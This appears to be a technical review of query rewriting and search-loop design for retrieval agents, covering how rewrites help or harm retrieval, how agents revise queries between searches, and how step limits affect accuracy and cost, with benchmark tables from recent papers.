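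| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | AmbigNQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 32.4 | 42.1 | 41.9 |
| Search with the original question | 30.5 | 45.8 | 43.2 |
| ChatGPT rewrites | 32.8 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Trained T5 rewrites | 34.4 | 47.8 | 45.7 |

On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, searching with the original wording gave worse results than not searching. Searching with the trained rewriter's queries scored 2.0 to 3.9 points higher than searching with the original question on all three datasets, and higher than searching with ChatGPT's rewrites on two of them. That was a good result for a small rewriter, although today's readers are much stronger than the ChatGPT of 2023.

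Many newer rewriters learn from the ranking of the search results instead of the reader's answer. In *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), a small model first learns to imitate a larger one, then makes several attempts at each question. Training favors the attempts that rank the right passage higher. The reward is based on the first 100 results because most rewrites leave the right passage outside a shorter list and would get no reward.

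Both kinds of training normally need annotated answers or passages. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) avoids these annotations for follow-up questions by using a language model to estimate how useful the retrieved documents are.

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports that two small query rewriters trained with reinforcement learning, TongSearch-QR and ConvSearch-R1 (both 2025), outperformed larger models. This result concerns search performance rather than the quality of final answers. A trained rewriter may need retraining if you change the retriever.

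### When rewriting improves the search

Ferrazzi and colleagues also tested rewriting on their four datasets. Their fixed pipeline had GPT-4o write a hypothetical answer for every query, while the agent could rewrite the query or leave it unchanged. The scores are NDCG@10, out of 100.

| Rewriting | FIQA | NQ | FEVER | CQADupStack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
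| HyDE for every query | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| Agent chooses | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

Ferrazzi and colleagues conclude that rewriting always helps, but both kinds of rewriting lowered the scores on FIQA and CQADupStack. Most of the average gain comes from FEVER. On the other three datasets, forced HyDE averaged 43.4, compared with 44.9 for no rewriting. The agent averaged 46.4, and its gain over no rewriting came entirely from NQ. The agent could choose when to rewrite, but its lead over forced HyDE may also come from its prompt, which varied by dataset. For FEVER, the prompt suggested turning the claim into a longer factual statement.

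With the reranker added, HyDE gained a point or two on FIQA and CQADupStack, probably because the reranker could push down the bad matches that HyDE brought in.

Results on FEVER may also overstate how well HyDE works. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, which GPT-4o has very likely seen in training, so the hypothetical passage may already contain the right names and facts. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) checked whether the gold evidence supported the generated text. When it didn't, HyDE and Query2Doc did worse on fact-checking benchmarks than a search with the plain claim, according to the summary in *Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026). HyDE will therefore probably help less on private documents that the model has never seen.

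The type of retriever matters as much as the type of question. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten rewriting methods with three retrievers: BM25, the embedding model BGE, and SPLADE, a neural keyword index that adds related words by itself. GPT-4.1 wrote the added text. The table gives average NDCG@10 across six datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100.

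| Text added to the question | BM25 | SPLADE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 50.3 | 56.9 |
| Keywords | 49.0 | 48.9 | 55.0 |
| One generated passage (Query2Doc) | 50.4 | 48.3 | 58.5 |
| Five generated passages (MUGI) | 50.3 | 48.1 | 58.9 |

The averages leave out three web-search collections because BGE's score for the plain questions on one of them is implausibly low. Rewriting raised BM25's scores by seven to eight points, lowered every SPLADE score, and changed BGE's scores by at most two points. Even with generated passages, BM25 scored lower than BGE did with the plain question.

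*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting helped weaker retrievers, but every technique lowered the best retriever's scores on every measure. Large gains in older papers often come from adding rewriting to BM25 or a weak embedding model, so you can't use them to predict how much rewriting will help a good retriever.

### How rewriting does harm

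Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, asked a small model, Ministral 8B, to make queries clearer and add relevant context, and then searched with the rewrite alone. Averaged over four versions of two embedding models, NDCG@10 fell by 9.0% on FIQA, stayed about the same on a set of scientific claims, and rose by 5.1% on TREC-COVID, a set of questions about the pandemic. The TREC-COVID result is uncertain because the set has only 50 questions.

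About 95% of the rewrites, helpful or not, replaced at least one word. Rewrites tended to help when the new word was more common in the documents. One TREC-COVID question used "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus, and changing it to "COVID-19" raised the question's score from 0.32 to 0.87.

On FIQA the rewrites often moved away from the documents' wording. One user asked about transferring stock into a Roth IRA, an American retirement account. The rewrite changed "transfer" to "rollover", a word that does not appear in the relevant document, and the score fell from 1 to 0. Another user asked how taking over someone's payments works. The model added "in e-commerce platforms", although the question was about personal finance. A third rewrite narrowed a general question about printing 1099 tax forms to one particular form.

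Rewrites can also drop a constraint. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the task was to name the 2000 movie that includes the song "All Star". ChatGPT left the word "song" out of its query and failed to find the answer, while the trained rewriter kept the word and found it.

Hypothetical answers can introduce false facts. In *Crafting the Path*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) show a generated passage that places the origin of coffee in ancient Egypt or Yemen instead of Ethiopia. They also split HotpotQA questions by whether the model could answer them without searching. With Query2Doc and Mistral-7B, NDCG@10 was 76.0 for questions the model could answer and 55.6 for those it couldn't. Part of that gap may exist because the second group is harder to search for, but those are also the questions that most need retrieval.

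### Keeping the original question

The simplest safeguard is to search with the original question as well. This also helped Lin and colleagues' agent on easy questions. When Baek and colleagues use BM25, they repeat the question three times before the added text so that the question's words keep most of the weight.

Merging the results for the original question and a rewrite can still push out good ones. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested this on 115 support questions at Dell, using one rewrite per question and reciprocal rank fusion. Across three rewriting prompts, the share of questions with the right article in the top ten fell from about 51% to between 44% and 48%. The share with it in the top three rose slightly, but not significantly. The two searches had few results in common, so results from the rewrite probably displaced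 lower-ranked but correct articles. The questions came from the articles themselves, which probably made the original wording unusually good for search.

It is also better to rerank with the original question. When Medrano and colleagues reranked the merged results with the rewrite instead, the right article came first for 8% to 16% of questions, compared with about 30% without any rewriting.

Shanian and colleagues had more success with merging. Their baseline used embeddings, a reranker and a step that removes near-duplicates. One test had 470 questions about roughly 512,000 synthetic company documents. HIT@10 is the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten.

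| Search | HIT@10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original question | 39.2 |
| Original question, reranking 100 results instead of 20 | 44.3 |
| HyDE alone | 39.5 |
| Query2Doc alone | 41.9 |
| Synonyms alone | 42.9 |
| Original question merged with Query2Doc | 47.9 |
| The same, but only if the first search looks weak | 43.6 |
| Original question, synonyms, comparison question and HyDE, merged | 51.7 |

Each method found documents that the others missed, which is why merging helped so much. The four-way result comes from a single run and combines searches that Shanian and colleagues ran separately. On AmbigNQ, where the methods found nearly the same documents, merging their results scored below the best single method. The Dell system already combined BM25 with embeddings, so one paraphrase could add less.

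To save model calls, Shanian and colleagues simulated a rule that adds Query2Doc only if the reranker scores the top result below 0.65. The rule rewrote 39% of the company questions and made the result worse in only one of 1,410 cases. But reranking 100 results improved results slightly more without calling a language model, so it makes sense to try that first.

A rule that looks only at the rewrite is less useful. Kotte trained a classifier to predict which rewrites would do harm, using information about the correct documents that a live system wouldn't have, but it still scored no better than never rewriting. Shanian and colleagues' rule probably does less damage because it keeps the original results and adds to them.

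The rewriting prompt also matters. Kotte's original prompt harmed 35.3% of FIQA queries. That fell to 23.6% with a stricter prompt that told the model to keep technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms exactly, add no constraints and stay close to the original length. A prompt that encouraged the model to expand freely harmed 42.4%. If users and documents already share the same vocabulary, it is better to leave complete questions unchanged by default.

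### Better search results and better answers

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee a right answer, so improvements in search are usually larger than improvements in answers. On AmbigNQ, Ma and colleagues' trained rewriter raised the share of questions whose retrieved text contained the answer from 76.4% to 82.2%, but exact match rose only from 45.8% to 47.8%. When the text contained the answer, the reader model matched the reference 58.4% of the time. It also got 42.1% of the questions right without any search, so some of the newly found passages were redundant.

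Shanian and colleagues found a similar gap with a newer reader, GPT-4.1. Always merging Query2Doc with the original search raised HIT@10 by 8.7 points on the company documents. On a sample of 200 of those questions, it raised the answers' word-overlap $F_1$ by 2.5 points, to 30.7. Their rule for rewriting only when the first search looks weak raised $F_1$ by 1.9 points, almost all of it from the 75 questions that triggered a rewrite, where $F_1$ rose by 4.8 points.

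Rewriting brings these gains but slows the response. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' pipeline, rewriting the query took about as long as writing the answer, and together the two steps took up nearly all of the response time. A smaller rewriting model would shorten the delay.

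## Changing the query between searches

A query rewritten before the first search can use only the question and what the model learned in training. When an agent searches repeatedly, each new query can also use information from earlier results, such as a founder's birthplace.

Agents often seem to take new query words from earlier search results. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analyzed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service, over six months of 2025. In a sample of sessions, they checked whether the words each query added to the previous one had appeared in earlier results from that session. On average, 54% had. This doesn't prove that the agents took the words from the results, since long documents contain many words an agent might have thought of anyway. However, the average also counts a query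 with no new words as 0%, which lowers it.

New query words that come from the model's memory are riskier. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the release years of books, including *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel that came out after the models' training data ended. In one run, GPT-5 handed the search to a second agent but asked it when Lord Huron's song of the same name came out. The second agent correctly found that the song came out in 2015, but that was the wrong answer to the user's question about the book.

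### Kinds of change

*ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training retrievers for agents, illustrates a sequence of queries with the question of which player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class returned to the team that drafted him and then won the MVP award in consecutive seasons. The first query names Bryant, and the page it finds shows that he won the award only once. The second query drops his name and adds "returned to original team". It finds Allen Iverson, who did return but also won only once. The third query adds "point guard", which fits the right answer, Steve Nash.

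At each point an agent can repeat its last query with trivial changes, add a constraint, drop one, or pivot to a new angle. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, sort these moves automatically by measuring how many words two consecutive queries share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two queries, their overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

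An overlap of 0.85 or more counts as a repeat, an overlap below 0.25 counts as a pivot, and anything in between counts as adding or dropping a constraint. The first two basketball queries share 4 of 11 words, an overlap of 0.36, and the second and third share 8 of 10, an overlap of 0.80.

The measure is easy to compute but crude. Adding one word to a query of six or more words always counts as a repeat, even if the word is a year that changes the results completely. A paraphrase that shares few words with the previous query counts as a pivot, even though it means the same thing.

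Ning and colleagues had a language model label the moves instead, which catches more paraphrases. They then reran the queries to see how much the results changed.

| Move | Share of moves (%) | Mean word overlap (%) | Mean overlap in results (%) | New words found in earlier results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (add a constraint) | 21.8 | 40 | 23 | 78 |
| Broaden (drop a constraint) | 9.0 | 45 | 23 | 53 |
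| Pivot | 37.1 | 25 | 7 | 70 |
| Repeat | 32.2 | 82 | 78 | 21 |

The average repeat in this table has a word overlap of 82%, just under Liu and Zhu's threshold, so their method would miss many of these repeats. The one-third share probably overstates how often a typical agent repeats itself. The logs don't mark where one agent's session ends, so Ning and colleagues grouped queries into sessions partly by similarity, which makes similar queries more likely to end up next to each other. Repeats were more common when the agent was looking for a fact, making up 43% of moves by the ninth step of those sessions. The logs don't record whether any session ended with a correct answer.

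Even a substantially reworded query returns many old results. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 26,482 recorded runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, with ten results per search. On average, the second search returned 7.6 new documents, the third 6.6, and searches from the eighth on 3.9. More than half of the pages the agent opened came back in a later search, often as the top result.

### Six agents with the same search engine

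Liu and Zhu ran six agents with open-weight models on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions to find out which habits go with correct answers. The agents all used the same harness and embedding retriever. Each search returned five results, and the agents could also open whole documents. Each run could last up to 128 steps ("turns" in the paper) and 150 minutes. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Agent | Correct (%) | Gold evidence found (%) | Searches (median) | Final context (median, thousand tokens) | Queries per search step | Pivots (%) | Repeats (%) |
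|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86 | 1.00 | 46.6 | 5.0 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84 | 1.00 | 58.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66 | 1.74 | 44.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72 | 1.49 | 55.9 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68 | 1.01 | 70.1 | 0.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52 | 1.87 | 47.5 | 0.0 |

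The most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches and the least accurate made 33. Accuracy correlated closely with recall, measured here as the share of relevant documents an agent had found by its 25th search ($r$ = 0.99, on a scale from −1 to 1). Accuracy correlated only weakly with the average size of the context at the end of a run ($r$ = 0.16).

Liu and Zhu treat these correlations only as a description of their six agents, and six points are too few to estimate a weak correlation precisely. If you treat the agents as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.16 runs from about −0.75 to 0.86, so context size could still have a strong effect in either direction. The interval around 0.99 starts at about 0.9, so the link with recall is unlikely to be chance. But the agents differ in size and training as well as in how they search, and a better model may both write better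 queries and use what it reads better.

On 366 questions, some agents found gold evidence and others didn't. Agents were right 73.8% of the time when they found it and 2.2% of the time when they didn't. Because both figures cover the same questions, the gap can't be explained by some questions being easier both to search for and to answer. The 2.2% figure also shows that agents almost never answered these questions correctly from memory alone.

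This comparison is between different agents on the same question. Controlling for recall in a regression across all the questions removed 56–60% of each stronger agent's lead over gpt-oss-120b. The rest must come from other differences, such as more careful reading. The comparison also can't separate skill at searching from knowing what to search for. An agent that already suspects the answer, as some do on BrowseComp questions, will find the right page more easily.

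Liu and Zhu repeated the experiment with four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions, using live web search. An LLM judge decided whether each run had gathered enough facts to answer. Accuracy again correlated strongly with the share of questions for which an agent had gathered enough facts ($r=0.99$) and only weakly with the number of tool calls ($r=0.12$). With four agents, these correlations can show only that the pattern is in the same direction as before.

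### Evidence not found and evidence not used

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never found the evidence, which Liu and Zhu call a retrieval gap, or despite having found it, which they call a utilization gap. Better queries can close a retrieval gap, but closing a utilization gap requires better reading or checking.

For five of the six agents, retrieval gaps caused 52–64% of the errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, utilization gaps caused 52%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Kimi but missed more questions because of retrieval gaps, so you can't tell from accuracy alone what to fix.

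These figures probably understate the share of errors due to search. A question has 2.9 gold documents on average, but a wrong answer counts as a utilization gap if the agent found even one of them. In 43% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, the model had missed at least one gold document.

In 55–67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the agent never found even a loosely relevant document and needed a different starting point. In the rest, it reached the right topic but missed the decisive page, so it needed a more precise final query.

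All six agents used the same retriever, so Liu and Zhu attribute the 27-point spread in how much gold evidence the agents found to their queries. That is mostly right, but the harness also contributed. About 11% of Tongyi-DeepResearch's search calls had the wrong format and never reached the retriever, and 38% of its runs ended without an answer, mostly because the context window filled up.

Better queries can also improve answers only up to a point. When Liu and Zhu gave GPT-4o all the relevant documents and no search tool, it still missed 12.5% of the questions.

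### Searches that add nothing

Liu and Zhu divide each run into episodes, which consist of one search and any pages the agent opens before the next search. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence. Most of these returned nothing relevant, and in the rest, the agent had already seen every relevant document returned.

The figure sounds worse than it is. A question has about six relevant documents on average, so if an agent makes 30 searches, at most about six can be productive and at least about 80% must add nothing. A search can also be counted as adding nothing when it rules out a wrong candidate, as the searches on Bryant and Iverson did.

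In their first five searches, agents found roughly half of the evidence they would gather in 25. By the fifth search, between 29% and 52% of runs had found a gold document, depending on the agent. Few runs found their first gold document after the 25th search.

Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, but their last useful result came only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later on average than in correct runs. Most of the extra length came after the last useful result. Between 48% and 64% of failed runs never found a gold document.

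When agents disagreed on a question, the ones that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average. But Liu and Zhu caution that long searches may be a result of failure at least as much as a cause of it. In that case, the agent keeps searching because its queries can't find the answer. A lower step limit would save tokens on such a run but wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

Agents that repeated themselves more were slightly less likely to find gold evidence on the same question, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the regression accounted for which agent was searching. Repeats may therefore mostly be a sign of a weak agent.

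### Two questions, two styles

GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate early and check it against the clues. Kimi K2.6 tried many different angles, and 70% of its moves were pivots. GLM correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi missed, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM missed. Liu and Zhu describe one question of each kind.

One question asked for a bird and gave clues about a state, including how its capitol ranks in height, its population growth, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighboring country. Kimi tested the clues against candidate states and capitals, such as Austin, Olympia and Phoenix. After 37 searches it identified Idaho and gave the correct answer, the mountain bluebird. GLM read the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered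 with the Himalayan monal after 38 searches.

One link in the other question's chain of clues was whoever wrote a 2020 article. This time GLM's style worked. It identified the person who had interviewed the author, added and dropped constraints until it found the author's name, and answered correctly after 37 searches in 19 steps. Kimi guessed at other details, such as "Animal Crossing" and "patience", and never found the author in 90 searches, 54 of them pivots.

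These two cases were hand-picked, but the wider results also show that neither style is better in general. Across the six agents, the share of pivots had little relation to accuracy, and within questions it had none.

### Changes you can make to the loop

The simplest change is to block near-duplicate queries. Stojanovska and colleagues found that 9% of 5,577 consecutive query pairs were slight rewordings of the same search, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Telling the models not to send equivalent queries helped little, so the harness has to check for them.

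Blocking repeated calls saves searches and context, but may not improve answers on its own. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a blocker for exact duplicates with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that require many tool calls. The model solved 25.3% of the tasks with the blocker and 25.1% without it, and still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of them. Training was more effective at reducing repeats. On BrowseComp-Plus, it cut the share of runs with a repeated call from 22.4% to 1.2%, but accuracy stayed the same. After similar training, two larger models solved about seven percentage points more of the tool-call tasks.

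A blocker for repeated queries should compare each new query with all the earlier ones. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, found that small agents often alternate between a new wording and an exact copy of an older query, which a check against only the last query would miss. The blocker should allow a query if a name or number has changed, however many words overlap. If the harness shortens the history, the shortened version should include a list of past queries. When Chen, Singh and colleagues deleted the record of the latest tool call, the model immediately repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

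You can also filter the results instead of changing the query. Chen, Wang and colleagues retrieved 100 candidates, removed the documents that earlier searches had returned and showed the agent the first ten that remained. A separate list gave the titles of earlier documents that matched again, so the agent could still open them. This list matters because about a quarter of the useful page visits were to documents from an earlier search. They used this design to collect training data and didn't test whether it improves answers.

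After several searches with nothing useful, the harness can prompt the agent to try a new angle. Liu and Zhu recommend a trigger of this kind but didn't test it, so the right number of empty searches is a guess; three is a reasonable start. A live system has no gold evidence to check against, but a small model can judge whether the latest results added a relevant fact. Pivoting alone didn't make agents more accurate, so the prompt should be specific, such as asking the agent to name the assumption behind its last few queries, drop it and start from a different clue. That might have helped GLM with the Idaho question. Agents seem to do this rarely without a prompt, since they seldom broadened a query in Ning and colleagues' logs.

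Sending several queries in one step has the best experimental support. Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, tested GPT-5 on 100 BrowseComp questions with a limit of 100 steps. It answered 66% correctly with one tool call per step and 68% with three, and using three calls cost 36% less and took 41% less time. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, which is about nine points either way for 100 questions.

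Parallel calls mainly do the same amount of searching in fewer steps. With three calls per step, GPT-5 reached 68% with a limit of only 25 steps, making about as many calls as it did one at a time under the 100-step limit. *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent trained to search in parallel. It answered about 44% of BrowseComp questions correctly in 60 steps of 3.5 calls each, while a different agent answered 41% correctly in 206 steps of one call each. Both made a little over 200 calls.

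Running searches in batches takes fewer steps, so the model rereads less text. Without caching, if the prompt is 1,000 tokens and each search adds 2,000, nine searches run one at a time use 100,000 input tokens, while three batches of three use 40,000.

Splitting a query can also improve the results. For a question about a soccer match, the single-call agent put the referee's nationality, the yellow cards, the substitutions and five different years into one query and found little. The parallel agent searched separately for the matches of two named referees and found the data it needed. The open-weight models that Lin, Liew and colleagues tested gained only one to three points from parallel calls, so it is worth measuring the gain on your own model.

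Asking the model for several calls per step worked better in a short message before every step than in the opening instructions. The message required three or four calls if the model needed any. A schedule that started with three calls per step and dropped to one after step 50 scored highest, at 74%, though with 100 questions its lead could be chance. Dropping to one call suits multi-hop questions, because queries sent together can't use each other's results.

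## Setting the limit on search steps

An agent that can't find the evidence may keep searching and never answer. A step limit caps the cost and waiting time of such runs, but a limit that is too low also cuts off runs that were about to succeed.

The right limit depends mostly on the questions. In several recent experiments, agents gained little beyond three to eight searches on ordinary multi-hop questions, while an agent working on very hard web questions was still gaining at 300 steps. To find a value for your own system, you can run a pilot with a high limit and see how many steps the correct runs took.

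### Why the number of steps matters

The model rereads its history at every step, so the number of input tokens it processes grows faster than the number of steps. If the opening prompt is 1,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, doubling a run from 10 steps to 20 raises its input from 100,000 tokens to 400,000 without caching.

In *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, and the size of the tool results accounted for only 4%. Those results were short, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens. A search that returns several passages adds much more text, so result size probably matters more for search agents.

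The limit has to cover the answer as well as the searches, so an agent limited to three steps can't finish a question that needs three searches in sequence.

The context window can also end a run before the step limit does. At 2,000 tokens per step, a 128,000-token window fills up after about 63 steps. A higher step limit has no effect unless the harness shortens the history.

### How accuracy depends on the limit

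Suppose the limit is $C$ steps. Let $F(C)$ be the share of runs that answer on their own within the limit, and $a(C)$ the share of those answers that are correct. Let $b$ be the share of correct answers among the remaining runs, from which the harness demands a forced answer. Overall accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc}(C)=F(C)\,a(C)+\bigl(1-F(C)\bigr)\,b$$

If the harness returns nothing when a run reaches the limit, $b$ is zero. The numbers in this example are invented:

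| Step limit | Runs that finish | Accuracy of those runs | Overall accuracy if $b=0$ | Overall accuracy if $b=30\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 85% | 76% | 64.6% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 92% | 74% | 68.1% | 70.5% |

The accuracy of finished runs falls as the step limit rises because the runs that need more steps tend to be on harder questions. The agent still answers the easy questions as well as before. Scoring only the finished runs would make the five-step limit look best, although it produces the fewest correct answers.

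To decide whether a higher limit is worthwhile, look only at the runs that it allows to finish. If $m$ is their accuracy, and $b$ stays the same, raising the limit from $C_1$ to $C_2$ changes overall accuracy by

$$\text{Acc}(C_2)-\text{Acc}(C_1)=\bigl(F(C_2)-F(C_1)\bigr)(m-b)$$

In the example, raising the limit from 5 to 10 steps lets another 25% of runs finish, and about 66% of those are correct. Raising it from 10 to 20 lets only another 7% finish, and about half of those are correct. If 30% of forced answers are correct, the second increase raises accuracy by 1.4 points. It would lower accuracy if the extra runs were correct less often than forced answers.

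That second increase also adds about 33,000 input tokens per question, averaged over all questions, given the token counts above and assuming that the newly finished runs take 15 steps on average. Nearly three quarters of those tokens go to the 8% of runs that still don't finish.

In practice $b$ also changes with the limit. Answers forced at 20 steps can draw on more evidence than answers forced at 10, but the runs still going at 20 steps are on the hardest questions.

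### Ordinary multi-hop questions

Accuracy levels off early on questions that need only a few documents. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) reports steady gains up to about three searches and little after that on two sets of multi-hop questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and on TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about single facts.

*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that plans its searches over a graph of linked facts. Its average score from an LLM judge over five benchmarks was 0.63 out of 1 with a limit of 2 planned steps. The score reached 0.67 at 8 steps and stayed there up to 16. On TriviaQA, 2 steps gave the best score, 0.82. Yao and colleagues used similar limits of 7 and 5 steps in 2022, despite having a much weaker model.

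If you already route questions by difficulty, you can give each route its own step limit. A single limit has to be high enough for the hardest questions, but it leads to unnecessary searches on easy ones only when the agent fails to stop by itself.

### Questions about several research papers

Longer tasks need a higher step limit. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 102 chains of questions about papers in computer vision and machine learning. The agent has to find the papers from indirect hints, open them and read particular figures and tables. It succeeds on a chain only if it answers every question correctly.

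Dong and colleagues tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls per question. For the models they tested, success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 but hardly changed from 10 to 15. Failures caused by reaching the limit fell sharply from 5 to 10 and only slightly from 10 to 15. Many of the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a figure or failing to reuse evidence from an earlier question. Each chain of questions counted for about one percentage point of the score, so the test was too small to detect a minor gain from raising the limit from 10 to 15.

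Scoring whole chains makes a low limit look especially bad. If a run has an independent 90% chance of finishing each question, only 66% of four-question chains finish completely. The same applies to any assistant that needs several search results to complete one job.

The best limit also varies between models. In successful chains, GPT-5.2 made 1.30 times as many tool calls as the shortest path annotators had marked, and Grok 4.1 made 3.07 times as many. A limit that is high enough for GPT-5.2 could stop Grok 4.1 before it finishes, so the limit is worth rechecking when the model changes.

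### Turn limits on BrowseComp-Plus

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Search*, varied two limits in tests on BrowseComp-Plus. Their harness divides the work between three roles, and gpt-oss-20b filled all three in this test. One chooses the next operation, one maintains the record of evidence, and one checks whether the evidence is sufficient when the agent proposes to stop. The scores below are the recall of the final set of documents. The experiment didn't measure whether answers were correct.

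| Turn limit | Recall (%) | Mean time (seconds) | Time for the slowest 5% of runs, at least (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.7 | 27 | 48 |
| 20 | 54.7 | 39 | 64 |
| 30 | 56.6 | 48 | 84 |
| 40 | 57.8 | 52 | 91 |
| 60 | 56.4 | 68 | 129 |
| 80 | 56.2 | 72 | 147 |

Only the improvement from 10 to 20 turns is clearly larger than random variation. When Wang, Ji and colleagues repeated the 40-turn experiment with three random seeds, recall was 55.0%, 57.8% and 61.5%. They chose 40 turns for their main experiments, but a limit of 20 takes about a quarter less time on average, and the three-point drop in recall could be noise. On the same benchmark, Liu and Zhu estimate that their agents would keep 86% to 92% of their accuracy with 20 searches, each with its page visits.

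The second limit was on how many searches an agent could make in a row. An agent that reached the limit had to choose which documents to keep, then either change direction or propose to stop. Recall was between 53.9% and 57.8% for every limit from 2 to 10. With a limit of 1 it was 52.0%, partly because choosing documents and changing direction each use a turn, which leaves at most 14 of the 40 turns for searches. With a limit of 5, up to 30 turns can be searches.

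Without a limit on consecutive searches, recall dropped to 35.4%. The model often searched until it ran out of turns and failed to choose documents in time. But it kept the documents that directly support the answer about as often as it did with a limit of 5 (60.9% versus 61.5%), so the harm to final answers may be smaller than the drop in recall suggests.

Raising the step limit can't help an agent that stops before reaching it. Wang, Ji and colleagues also built a version of Suresh and colleagues' agent with gpt-oss-20b. It had found 29.8% of the evidence by turn 4 and the same share by turn 32.

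### Very hard web questions

*Search More, Think Less* gives the clearest evidence for a high limit. Its agent, SMTL, searches in parallel, so a limit of 100 steps allows roughly 350 tool calls. Raising the limit from 100 to 300 steps increased accuracy on BrowseComp from 43.6% to 48.6%. Gains were smaller on GAIA, whose general-assistant tasks usually need fewer steps (74.8% to 75.7%), and on WebWalkerQA, which tests website navigation (74.9% to 76.5%).

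The paper reports the 100-step score on BrowseComp as 43.6% in its main results and 44.6% in its efficiency comparison. The higher limit therefore raised the score by four or five points. The average run grew from 60.4 to 150.7 steps, so each additional correct answer took between 1,800 and 2,300 extra steps.

Most of that extra work went into runs that still failed. The OPPO team tested limits from 50 to 300 steps on BrowseComp and found that the median length of successful runs hardly changed, while the median for failed runs stayed close to each limit. With a limit of 300 steps, about half of the questions ended in failure, so roughly a quarter or more of all runs must have reached or nearly reached the limit.

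The team concludes that SMTL fails mostly because it runs out of steps, not because it settles on a wrong answer too soon. That fits the gain on BrowseComp, but the training may also have encouraged long runs. The team excluded failed attempts that reached the turn limit from reinforcement learning, so the model got no penalty for running to the limit.

SMTL can use 300 steps only because its harness shortens the history. When the history reaches 128,000 tokens, the agent writes an updated plan, and the harness deletes everything before it. An ordinary ReAct agent would probably fill its context window long before step 300.

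The results on BrowseComp-Plus and BrowseComp seem to differ on how many search steps hard questions need, but they come from different agents. BrowseComp-Plus also has a fixed collection of pages, whereas SMTL searches the live web, where an agent can plausibly keep finding new leads for longer. If your agent searches a company's documents, the lower figures are probably a better guide.

### The limit used in training

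Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning with a limit on the number of steps. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tested how the training limit affects an agent that later runs under a different limit. They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,000 multi-hop questions with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, then tested each agent under all four limits. The table shows the average exact match over five question sets for agents trained with Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer.

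| Limit in training | Tested with 4 turns | 8 turns | 16 turns | 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| 8 turns | 21.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 16 turns | 36.0 | 38.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| 32 turns | 22.1 | 39.1 | 42.8 | 43.3 |

The agent trained with 8 turns lost more than half its score when the limit fell to 4. It averaged 4.0 searches when it had more turns. Under the 4-turn limit, no agent averaged more than 3.0 searches, so four turns probably allow three searches and an answer. An agent used to making four searches would often have run out of turns before it could answer. If unfinished runs scored zero and the others were as accurate as before, fewer than half of its runs finished.

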